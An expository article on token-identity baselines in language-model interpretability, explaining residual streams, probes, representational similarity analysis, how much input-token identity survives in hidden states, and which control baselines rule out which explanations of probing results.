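# Token-identity baselines in studies of meaning inside language models

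## What does it mean to say a model's internal state encodes meaning?

A token-identity baseline is a control for research on the inside of language models. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, usually to whatever might come next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Researchers can recover information from these lists, such as the latitude of a city, the century in which someone lived, or the emotion of a character in a story, and many conclude that the model represents these things. The baseline applies the same analysis to numbers that depend only on which words the text contains, before the network has processed the text. If the baseline scores nearly as well, the original result may come from the words themselves rather than the network's processing.

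### From a sentence to a hidden state

A fixed program called the tokenizer splits a sentence such as "The river bank flooded" into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. For example, "flooded" might be split into "flood" and "ed". The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary. These numbers are arbitrary. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), "cat" is 5847 and "dog" is 8392, and you can't tell from the numbers that cats and dogs are alike.

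The likeness comes in at the next step. The model has a table with one row per vocabulary item, the embedding matrix, and it looks up the row for each token. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, put the usual size at 50,000 to 100,000 rows. Each row is a vector, hundreds of numbers long in a small model and thousands or more in a large one. This vector is the token embedding, or layer 0. Training sets the rows and afterwards they stay put, so "bank" gets the same vector here as in "The bank raised its rates." (Some models also add a vector for the token's position, which does not depend on the other words either.)

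Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. One part, attention, brings in context from other tokens. At each position, it computes a weighted average of vectors from different positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. In GPT-style models, the average covers only the current position and earlier ones, so attention at "bank" can bring in information from the earlier word "river" but not from the later word "flooded". The other part, a small network called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately.

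Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to the vector already at that position, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After two layers, the vector at "bank" is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the embedding of "bank", the a's are attention outputs and the m's are MLP outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the same sum for any number of layers, leaving aside some rescaling steps. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state.

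The sum always includes h₀, which complicates studying meaning this way. Later layers can cancel part of the embedding by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do roughly that, but any information that isn't removed stays. A hidden state at "bank" therefore mixes information that depends on the river with information that would be there in any sentence containing the word.

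### Probes and geometry

Nobody can look at four thousand numbers and see a meaning in them, so researchers rely on two kinds of indirect evidence.

One way to test whether hidden states encode a property is to train a probe, a simple predictor that tries to recover the property from them. A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the hidden state. Training fits only W and b and leaves the language model unchanged. To probe for latitude, for example, a researcher runs several thousand city names through the model, saves one hidden state for each, fits the probe on most of the cities and scores it on the rest. Because the probe is scored on cities it wasn't trained on, it can't score well just by memorising the list.

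The usual measure for a numerical property such as latitude is R-squared, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value is worse than guessing the average. For a yes-or-no property, the measure is often AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

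A text of several tokens has several hidden states, but most analyses use a single vector. As Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, the two standard choices are to average the hidden states over all positions or to keep only the one at the last token. The choice determines which words can skew the result.

The other kind of evidence is the geometry of the vectors, that is, which ones lie near each other. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors spreads out most, and plotting the vectors along the first two gives a picture with, for example, animals in one corner and vehicles in another.

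Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. The researcher tabulates the dissimilarity between every pair of items under one description, does the same under another, and correlates the two tables. As *Representational geometry* explains, this avoids having to match the units of two systems. For example, human ratings of word similarity and hidden states have no units in common, but both yield a table of pairs. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) applies the method at every layer. It compares the hidden states with several tables, including one from word-association responses and one from fastText, a set of static word vectors (one fixed vector per word, learned from a large body of text).

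### From readable to represented

The inference at issue is that if a property can be read from a model's hidden states, the model represents it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, finds that this kind of decoding underlies claims that models represent syntax, the state of a chess board, truth, the beliefs of fictional characters, and pain.

A well-known limit of probing is that a successful probe shows only that information is present. Barez and colleagues stress that the model may never use it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind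 that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map does not represent the ink, because someone navigating by it uses only the information about the streets. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the others, researchers have to intervene on the hidden states and observe the model's behaviour.

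Token-identity baselines address a different, earlier question about where the information came from. Items that share a label often share words, or contain different words with similar vectors. Stories about grief, for example, often mention funerals. The embeddings of those words enter the residual stream at the start and may well still be there at layer 20, so a probe for grief can succeed from the tokens alone. Testing on held-out stories doesn't rule this out, because those stories often mention funerals too.

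The problem is even cruder for properties of single words. The same words appear in training and testing, so the probe can learn a word list. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) mentions this weakness in passing.

A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predict from hidden states which capabilities a user's query calls for. They are between 92% and 95% accurate in three models of eight or nine billion parameters, but a classifier given only word counts, with no language model involved, reaches 83%. On queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes fall to between 60% and 62% and the word-count classifier falls to 39%, so the gap between them grows from roughly 10 points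 to more than 20. The hidden states therefore hold something that the word counts miss, but the probes' original accuracy alone didn't show how much.

### Six sentences and two topics

An invented example shows how little it takes to encode meaning. Each word has a vector of two numbers. The first is high for words that often appear in text about kitchens, and the second is high for words that often appear in text about the sea. (Real embeddings have far more dimensions, and the dimensions are unnamed.) Each sentence's vector is the average of its word vectors.

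| Sentence | Vectors of its three words | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks stir soup | (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3), (0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Chefs salt stew | (0.8, 0.0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2) |
| Garlic flavours broth | (0.9, 0.0), (0.8, 0.1), (1.0, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Sailors hoist sails | (0.1, 0.9), (0.1, 0.7), (0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.8) |
| Crews drop anchor | (0.2, 0.6), (0.3, 0.3), (0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.6) |
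| Wind pushes boats | (0.1, 0.8), (0.3, 0.4), (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.7) |

Every method from the previous pages now "finds" the topic, even though no network has processed any of these sentences. Their vectors were made only by looking up numbers and averaging them. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives a positive result for every cooking sentence and a negative one for every sailing sentence, so its AUC is 1. Cosine similarity is at least 0.98 between any two sentences on the same topic and at most 0.56 between sentences on different topics. For RSA, the six sentences make fifteen pairs, whose cosine distances have a correlation of 0.96 with a table that has 0 for "same topic" and 1 for "different topic".

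"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same five words, and averaging ignores word order, so their average word vectors are identical. No probe on these averages, however complex, can tell the two sentences apart. Over any collection of such pairs, a probe for whether the human gets bitten will have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

A transformer can do better, because attention gives different results when the words come in a different order. But one sentence ends in "man" and the other in "dog", so a probe on the last token's hidden state could separate this pair using only that word's embedding. Adding "yesterday" to the end of both sentences makes the last token the same, so any difference between the final hidden states has to come from the words before it.

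### Token identity, word associations and context

A probe may score well because of token identity, meaning that examples with the same label share words. The six sentences rule this out because no word appears in more than one of them. A word-count probe trained on four of the sentences has seen none of the words in the other two, so it has no basis for labeling them.

Word associations stored in the embedding separate them. "Soup" and "broth" are different tokens with similar vectors, so a probe trained on one will carry over to the other. Real embedding matrices contain many such associations, which are present before the first layer runs. Papadimitriou and Prince ran RSA on the input embeddings of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, and found that distances between words correlate with human similarity judgments. The correlation was close to its final level within the first 10,000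 steps of training. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, grouped the input embeddings of several models by nearest neighbours. Personal names and place names fell into separate clusters, and the places sorted further by country. In the model Albert, years were nearly in order: for 96% of the year tokens from 1816 to 2021, the token was among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after.

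These vectors are learned from large amounts of text, so they reflect the contexts in which each word has appeared, but not the context it appears in now. A single fixed vector for "bank" has to combine the lender and the riverside, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and the vector for "salt" in the invented example mixes associations with the kitchen and the sea for the same reason. Whether such associations already count as meaning is disputed. Either way, they are a property of the vocabulary, and finding them again at layer 20 is not evidence that the layers in between produced them.

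The remaining possibility is computation over the context, where the hidden state depends on how these particular words combine, as it must to represent who bit whom. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a plausible natural case, the difference between coherent and incoherent statements. Information about coherence is weak or absent at the input embedding, grows from layer to layer, and still predicts coherence in families of statements that the probe was not trained on. Word associations at layer 0 cannot easily account for that pattern. The paper notes that this does not show that the model has a concept of impossibility, because the model often labels different kinds of incoherence as paradox, and a direction that predicts the model's labels may play no part in producing them.

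Most published results reflect a mixture of token identity, stored associations and contextual processing. A token-identity baseline, in the broad sense, is the same analysis run on a representation that reflects only which tokens occurred. A baseline built from word counts captures token identity alone, while one built from word vectors also captures the associations stored in them. The increment over the baseline is what the hidden states predict beyond it, and this is the part of a score that can count as evidence of contextual processing.

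## How much of a hidden state still reflects its input token?

A hidden state is the token's embedding, h₀, plus a vector u, the sum of everything the layers have added. The embedding can become hard to find either because the layers cancel part of it or because u grows so large that h₀ is only a small part of the total.

Adding u to h₀ removes information only if u cancels part of h₀. Suppose that u is three times as long as h₀ and lies entirely in directions that embeddings don't use. A linear probe that reads only the directions used by embeddings would then recover h₀ exactly, even though the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the embedding is only 1/√10, or about 0.32.

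*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard GPT-style transformers, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token, both at random initialisation and after training. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts produced the same state. Since the whole prompt is recoverable in principle, including tokens from far back, recoverability in principle is a poor guide to how much a hidden state reflects its own token. It is more useful to ask whether a simple probe can read the token, and how much the token affects where the vector lies.

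### Two measurements from 2019

Early work on these questions mostly used BERT, a transformer in which each position attends to the whole text rather than only the part before it. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, ran 408 short passages through it. At each layer they trained a linear map to turn a hidden state back into the input vector at the same position, then looked for the input vector in the passage nearest to the map's output. At the last of the twelve layers, this found the right token 93% of the time. Without the trained map, the same search worked well up to layer 4 and then steadily less well.

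The 93% comes from choosing among the tokens of one passage, 58 on average, which is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. The input vectors also included BERT's position vectors, so a map that recovered only the position could still have picked the right token. Brunner and colleagues think position can't be the whole explanation, because another study had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

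They also found that the form of the identity information changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, while a map trained on layer 12 worked at least as well on most earlier layers as on layer 12 itself.

The same paper measures how much each input token contributes to a hidden state by calculating how far a tiny change in each input vector would move that state. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. The last-layer figure is still around six times an equal share among 58 tokens, and the position's own token was still the largest single contributor in about 70% of cases. So within the same study, most tokens were easy to identify from states to which they contributed only about a tenth.

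*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the hidden states of the same word in different sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older type of network that isn't a transformer. These hidden states became less alike from layer to layer, and in GPT-2's last layer they were hardly more alike than those of two random words.

The best-known number in the paper is the maximum explainable variance. For one word at one layer, it is the share of the variation among the word's hidden states that lies along a single direction:

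MEV = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The σ's are the singular values of the table of hidden states, ordered from largest to smallest. They measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Ethayarajh treats this proportion as an upper limit on how well one static vector could replace all of a word's hidden states. On average, it was below 5% in every layer of every model tested.

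To get that figure, Ethayarajh subtracts the share of variance that one direction explains for a random collection of words. That share can be substantial because hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone. The correction makes little difference for BERT and ELMo, but in most layers of GPT-2 the uncorrected value is around 30%.

The percentages also seem to leave out each word's average vector. The formula doesn't show this, but the numbers are hard to explain otherwise. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. If the averages were included, a single direction would have to account for at least about 60% of any word's vectors, not 30%. The 5% therefore most likely describes how a word's hidden states vary around their average. The average, which stays the same from sentence to sentence, is the part that would identify the token.

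### How both findings can be true

Brunner and colleagues tried to tell different tokens apart from their hidden states, while Ethayarajh compared hidden states of the same word. Every hidden state of "bank", for example, has the same input token, so the token can't explain the differences between them.

Token identity can also be easy to read from hidden states when it accounts for very little of their variation across a whole vocabulary. In an invented model with only two words, each hidden state has 101 numbers. The first number is 1 for "bank" and −1 for "tree". The other hundred depend only on the context, and each has a variance of 1. If the two words are equally common, the first number also has a variance of 1, so the word accounts for 1/101 of the total variance, just under 1%. Among the hidden states of "bank" alone, no direction explains more than 1% of the variance. Yet a probe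 that uses only the first number identifies the word every time.

A small share of the variance can matter in other ways too. When Ethayarajh used the leading direction of each word's hidden states as a static vector, the vectors from BERT's first layer matched human similarity ratings better than established static vectors. On one standard set of word pairs, the correlation was 0.315, against 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for fastText. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) finds a related mismatch at the output end of two recent open models, where the directions that favour particular output words lie almost entirely outside the directions in which hidden states vary.

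The 5% figure does not show that token identity has disappeared by the later layers, nor does the 93% figure show that a late hidden state mostly reflects its input token.

Cosine similarity to the original embedding has the same problem. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues report that this similarity "dropped substantially" by the middle layers, but they give no figures. They conclude that deeper hidden states no longer correspond to individual tokens, so arrows drawn between words from attention weights are misleading. The warning about the arrows is reasonable, since a late hidden state mixes information from many positions. But similarity to the embedding can fall a long way while the token remains fully readable, as the example with u shows. Brunner and colleagues saw something like this in BERT, where looking for the nearest input vector failed more and more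 often but a trained map still worked.

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) follow the word "ashamed" in one film review through a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether reviews are positive. Through layer 9, the token embedding nearest to the hidden state at "ashamed" is that of "ashamed" itself. It drops to second place at layer 10, behind a separator token, and is no longer among the top five at layer 11. This is only one word, and the fine-tuning probably affected the last layers most, but the embedding remained recognisable for most of the network even without a trained map.

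### Shared words and different meanings

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a model represents texts as similar when they share words but differ in meaning. Each test has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that keeps most of the anchor's words but changes its meaning. For example, the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" is paired with the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and a distractor that replaces "inside" with "outside". The model passes if its representations of the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to that of the distractor. If the distances were random, it would pass a third of the time.

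They ran this test at every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts. The sentences came from SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 image captions with paraphrases and distractors, and from CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that gave 125,000 triplets. Shared words caused errors at every layer. When the researchers averaged the hidden states over all tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. When they used only the last token, it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. With both methods, the success rate was higher in the later layers, but there were still many errors on the captions.

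Some captions differ from their distractors only in word order, as with the dog and the man. For example, "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" has the distractor "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". Averaged hidden states can distinguish the two only if context has added information about word order.

Failures on most other captions are harder to interpret. The distractor shares most of the anchor's meaning as well as most of its words, as with a motorcycle outside a building and a motorcycle inside one. A model that represented the scene well might still put the two captions close together. The test shows that the distances don't reliably reflect small differences in meaning, but it doesn't measure how much of the error comes from the tokens.

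In the same study, the researchers measured token identity more directly by training a linear probe at each layer to recover the input token. Unlike Brunner and colleagues, they searched the entire vocabulary for the token and compared the probe's output with token embeddings that contain no position information.

Token identity was very easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around the middle of the network. It then became somewhat easier to read, before getting harder again near the end. A steady shift from words to meaning would not produce this pattern. Surprisingly, shared words caused the most errors in the triplet tests in the same layers where the token was hardest to read. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model is re-encoding its input in these layers. If so, shared words could still make the representations of two sentences more similar, even though a linear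 probe can no longer identify those words exactly.

Meaning doesn't become dominant in those layers either. On a broad benchmark of text-embedding tasks, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, fell in the middle layers and recovered near the top. Scores for clustering and reranking didn't dip. The accuracy of a word-sense probe, tested on two versions of Gemma 3, did dip in the middle layers, and in the later layers it never rose above its level in the early ones.

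The dip occurs at roughly 40% to 60% of the network's depth. In most of the models, the hidden states within a text are also most compressed there, varying along the fewest directions. Skean and colleagues had associated this compressed region with the best representations, but Rizwan and colleagues found better ones in later layers, as the states spread out again. Compression can't fully explain the dip, because the dip also appeared in a model whose attention covers the whole text and whose compression hardly changed with depth.

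### What further training changes

Up to about the middle of the network, the versions of Llama and Gemma with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, had nearly the same success rates on the triplet tests as the untuned versions. The tuned versions improved faster in later layers, though they also continued to make many mistakes on the captions.

Metric learning addresses the problem more directly, by training a model to put texts with the same meaning close together. The two models trained this way passed nearly all the CounterFact tests, but a model can pass those by matching names. For example, the prompt "Justin Fleming was originally from" has a paraphrase also about Fleming and a distractor about Andrew Durante. On the captions, these models did best when the distractor changed the main object and struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour,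 or a relation, such as who does what to whom.

These errors can carry over to tools built on hidden states. BERTScore grades a summary by comparing the hidden states of its tokens with those of another text. Rizwan and colleagues used a language model to write passages that reused a document's words but were about something else. BERTScore graded such a passage at least as highly as the real summary for 64% of 500 documents. BARTScore, which grades a text by the probability a language model assigns it, did so for 20%.

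### The same word or the same meaning

Varying words and meanings independently separates them more cleanly. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, do this with pairs of sentences, each containing a target word. There are four conditions, shown here with invented examples.

| Condition | Target word | Meaning | Example pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-lemma | Same | Same | "The bank approved the loan" / "Her bank raised its fees" |
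| Polysemy | Same | Different | "The bank approved the loan" / "We fished from the bank" |
| Synonym | Different | Same | "The bank approved the loan" / "The lender raised its fees" |
| Cross-lemma | Different | Different | "The bank approved the loan" / "The violin needs new strings" |

(A lemma is a word's dictionary form, so "bank" and "banks" count as the same word.)

The study covers 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have labelled the sense of each word. For each sentence, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the values of the neurons inside each MLP at the last token of the target word. The MLP uses these values to compute what it adds to the residual stream, so the study measures what the layers do with the stream rather than the stream itself. Researchers often call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and take this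 as a sign that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa wanted to know how often such a neuron is simply responding to the same word.

In all nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, polysemy pairs overlapped more than synonym pairs, so a shared word form produced more similar activity than a shared meaning did. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for polysemy pairs and 0.076 for synonym pairs. The result also held on Wikipedia sentences in the three models the researchers checked. Ait Hou and Hwa find the same confusion of word form with meaning in the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break internal states down into more interpretable parts.

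The comparison somewhat favours word form, because two occurrences of "bank" differ at most in inflection, while synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning. The gap would probably be smaller with perfect synonyms.

To express the size of the effect, the paper defines a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (polysemy − synonym) / (same-lemma − cross-lemma)

Each term is the average overlap in that condition. If a shared word adds F to the overlap, a shared meaning adds M, and the two effects are additive, then R equals (F − M)/(F + M). R is 0 when the two contribute equally and 1 when only the word contributes. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last. Under these assumptions, a shared word adds about 6.5 times as much as a shared meaning in the first layer and about 1.8 times as much in the last.

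### Does the effect come from the embeddings?

Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated R from the raw token embeddings. They report a range of 0.71 to 0.88, although their full results include 0.891 for Pythia 12B. A word such as "bank" has one embedding for all its senses, so polysemy pairs overlap as much as same-lemma pairs in the raw embeddings, apart from differences in inflection. R falls below 1 only because synonyms tend to have more similar embeddings than unrelated words.

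They reason that if R is higher among the neurons than among the embeddings, the model must be strengthening the effect and not merely inheriting it. They conclude that the model does strengthen it, but their figures support this only for the first layer of some models. The paper numbers that layer 0, though it comes after the token embeddings.

| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer value |
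|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

In BERT and ELECTRA, the two models that can also use later words as context, R is already below its embedding value in the first layer. In the GPT-style models, R is above that value in the first layer, mostly by 0.03 or less but by almost 0.10 in LLaMA-2 13B. In every later layer for which the paper lists a value, R is lower than in the embeddings. One would expect this if the neurons inherited their sensitivity to word form from the embeddings and context gradually weakened it.

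That doesn't prove inheritance either. An MLP can itself change similarities, so a ratio calculated from neurons isn't strictly comparable with one calculated from embeddings. LLaMA-2's first layer may really amplify the effect, but the claim that the effect is "not merely inherited" doesn't hold for these models in general. The main finding, that word form outweighs meaning, doesn't depend on that claim.

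Another of the paper's results needs checking. Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing 20 directions associated with word form, under 1% of the total, shrinks the gap in overlap between polysemy and synonym pairs in GPT-2 from 0.119 to 0.047. But they also report that overlap rises for polysemy pairs and falls for synonym pairs, which would widen the gap. The signs of these two changes may be reversed.

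Most neurons in GPT-2 appear to carry little information about which sense of a word is meant. Fewer than 1% responded very differently to a word's two senses. A probe given only neurons that respond alike to both senses recognised the word about 85% of the time but got the sense right only 42% of the time, close to chance. With the sense-sensitive neurons, it got the sense right 91% of the time.

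Excluding layer 0 is a common research practice, but it doesn't remove the influence of word identity from the layers above. *From Associations to Activations* excludes layer 0 from its comparison with word associations on the grounds that static embeddings reflect word identity more than context. Without that layer's result, readers can't tell how much of the structure in later layers was already in the input embeddings. Ethayarajh kept the input layer as a baseline for this reason.

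### Misspelled words

If a hidden state mostly reflects what a word means in its context, a typo should hardly change it. Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (*Semantics or spelling?*, 2024) replaced one random letter in each of 68,725 words. They placed the original and the misspelled version in the same 100-word passage, averaged the last-layer hidden states over each version's tokens, and compared the two averages. They tested versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BLOOM.

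Words that were originally a single token changed the most. For these, the average rank correlation between each word's two vectors was about 0.5, where 1 means the numbers in both vectors come in the same order. The researchers preferred rank correlation to cosine similarity, which a few extreme numbers can dominate. Words that already consisted of many tokens hardly changed. The surrounding passage helped BERT and XLNet noticeably but made almost no difference for RoBERTa, BLOOM and the larger versions of GPT-2.

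The tokenizer explains much of this. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "contenders" as one token but splits "contelders" into "cont", "e", "ld" and "ers", so one wrong letter replaces the word's single embedding with four others. A word that was already split into several tokens keeps more of them when a letter is wrong.

The experiment by Matthews and colleagues shows that the way a tokenizer splits a word can have a large effect on hidden states, even with plenty of context. It doesn't support their conclusion that a single typo destroys 40% to 60% of a word's "semantic identity", because a correlation of 0.5 between two vectors doesn't mean that half the meaning is gone. It may also be useful for a model to represent that a word is misspelled. And in GPT-2, the last-layer state at "cont" serves mainly to predict the next token, which here is another piece of the misspelling, so averaging over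 the pieces mixes in predictions about spelling.

Later work suggests that models can repair much of this damage internally. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gives models text one character at a time, so the usual word tokens never enter the network. It then compares the hidden states at each layer with the embeddings of those missing tokens. A substantial fraction of the missing tokens was recoverable in every model tested.

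A hidden state can reflect a word's identity because the input embedding has persisted through the layers. A model can also work out the word's identity from the tokens around it and represent it in much the same form as an embedding. A probe that reads "contenders" from layer 15 may therefore be detecting the original embedding from layer 0 or a reconstruction from the layers in between.

A hidden state also doesn't always divide neatly into a token part and a context part. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) compares uses of the same word that differ only in the text before it. Part of the hidden state at the word depends on the particular combination of word and use, and this part grows with depth. A linear map from the preceding context can't account for it, and using a small neural network instead raised the share explained by context by at most 0.03 at any layer.

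## Which baselines can be built, and what does each rule out?

If hidden states score higher than a baseline, the conclusion we can draw depends on what the baseline contained. The table lists eight baselines, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

| Baseline | What the probe gets | What a higher score from hidden states rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or majority guess | Nothing | Lucky guessing |
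| Keyword counts | How often each word occurs | Telltale words alone |
| Last token's embedding | One fixed vector | The final token alone |
| Mean of all input embeddings | The average of the text's token vectors | Averaging a fixed score for each token |
| External word vectors | The same average, from GloVe or similar | The same, with associations from another body of text |
| Entity vectors | One fixed vector for the right person or place | That entity's fixed associations |
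| Trained embeddings, random layers | Embeddings mixed by untrained layers | Embeddings plus architecture |
| Fully randomised network | States of a network with no training | Token identity plus architecture |

The order is only rough. The two randomised networks at the bottom can be easier to beat than some of the baselines above them.

### Guessing and word counts

With K possible labels, random guessing is right 1/K of the time. Always giving the most common label is right as often as that label occurs, which can be much more often. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed GPT-2 for coreference, which here means whether two phrases in a sentence refer to the same thing. A linear probe scored 81.2%, which is 31 points above chance. But one of the two answers is correct 78.3% of the time, so always giving that answer would score only about 3 points less than the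 probe.

Keyword counts are the simplest baseline that uses the text at all. The researcher turns each text into a list of numbers, one per word, and trains a classifier on the lists. The usual weighting, called TF-IDF, is

weight of word w in a text = (count of w in the text) × log(N / N_w)

where N is the number of texts and N_w is the number that contain w. A word such as "the", which occurs in nearly every text, gets a weight near zero. Many researchers also count two-word phrases, so that "not good" gets its own number.

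In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word and phrase counts reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). For sentiment they reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a method based on hidden states. The paper attributes the sentiment gap to meaning that depends on how words combine, as in "not bad" or sarcasm. That may explain part of the gap, but word counts also miss the associations between words that embeddings store. An embedding baseline is needed to tell how much of the gap comes from each.

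### The model's own embeddings

The last token's embedding is easy to get because it is layer 0 at the position where the researcher reads the hidden state. It is the right baseline for a one-token word but usually too weak for longer texts. If every sentence in a dataset ends with a full stop, beating this baseline shows only that some information reached the full stop from earlier in the sentence. Attention could do this by copying a single informative word.

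The mean of all input embeddings is a much better test. For a text whose n tokens have embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the baseline vector is their average. A linear probe with weights w and constant b then computes

w · (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b = average over all tokens of (w · eᵢ + b)

As the right-hand side shows, the probe gives each vocabulary item a fixed score and averages the scores over the text. For sentiment, this amounts to a dictionary of positive and negative words, in which "superb" and "magnificent" get similar scores because they have similar vectors. The word "good" gets the same score after "not" as after "very".

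When hidden states score higher than the plain average, the reason is often context, but unequal weighting of words can also explain it. The average weights every token equally, so one "dreadful" in a 200-word review counts for only 1/200 of the total. A network that gave more weight to words of judgement would do better, even if it ignored word order and never combined two words. Researchers can test for this by letting the baseline learn a weight for each vocabulary item along with its score.

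### Word vectors from outside the model

The embeddings of a closed model such as Claude aren't public, so outside researchers can't average them. They can use static word vectors instead. Barenholtz splits each text into words, looks up a 300-number vector for each one and averages the vectors, skipping words that have none. The GloVe vectors cover 400,000 words and were trained on 6 billion tokens of text. The Word2Vec set has 3 million entries, including phrases such as "New York", and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. These vectors stand for whole words, which helps with names that a tokenizer would split.

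A language model has usually learned from far more text than GloVe, so its lead over this baseline may come entirely from richer associations for each word rather than from context. For an open model, this baseline is worth running alongside the mean of the model's own embeddings.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared a multilingual version of BERT with fixed vectors on part of speech, that is, whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on. They measured how many bits of uncertainty about the answer remain once a probe has seen each representation. For English, the uncertainty starts at 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.64 with vectors that the probe learns from scratch for each word, to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT. So word identity removes 82% of the uncertainty, the associations in fastText another 7%, and BERT's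 hidden states another 4%. (Part of fastText's gain probably comes from words that were missing from the probe's training data.)

In six of the eleven languages tested, fastText did as well as BERT or slightly better. In theory fastText can't do better, because the word, and anything that depends only on it, can be recovered from BERT's hidden state. So the probes, which were trained on limited data, didn't extract all the information in that state. BERT did better in all eleven languages on a task that depends more on context, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, but the largest gain was 12% of the initial uncertainty.

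Averaging works poorly for names because the average for "George Washington" mixes the associations of every George with those of the president, the city and the state. Barenholtz therefore also uses Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, trained on the words around links to that article and on the articles it is linked with. Like GloVe's, these vectors are fixed, but each one represents a single person or place.

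Beating this baseline is good evidence that the hidden states hold more than an entity's fixed associations. Failing to beat it is harder to interpret, because Barenholtz had already matched each name to its article. A language model has to identify which Washington a name refers to, and that can require processing the context.

### Randomised networks

A randomised network has the same architecture and tokenizer as the trained one, but some or all of its weights are random. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) describes a version that keeps the trained input embeddings and the final normalisation step and randomises only the layers. It draws every entry of the layers' weight matrices from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and it sets the biases to 0 and the normalisation gains to 1. The default σ for the models in that study is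 0.02. Researchers should report the σ they use, because larger weights add more random output to the embeddings.

If the real hidden states do better than this network, which differs only in its randomised layers, the difference comes from what the layers learned. But random layers can also make the information in the embeddings harder for a probe to recover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) probed Pythia-160m, a small model, for the coordinates of places. R-squared was about 0.45 at the embeddings and fell to about 0.38 after the last randomised layer. A trained layer that scored 0.42 would beat the randomised one but do worse than the embeddings alone, so the comparison should also include the score at the embeddings (layer 0).

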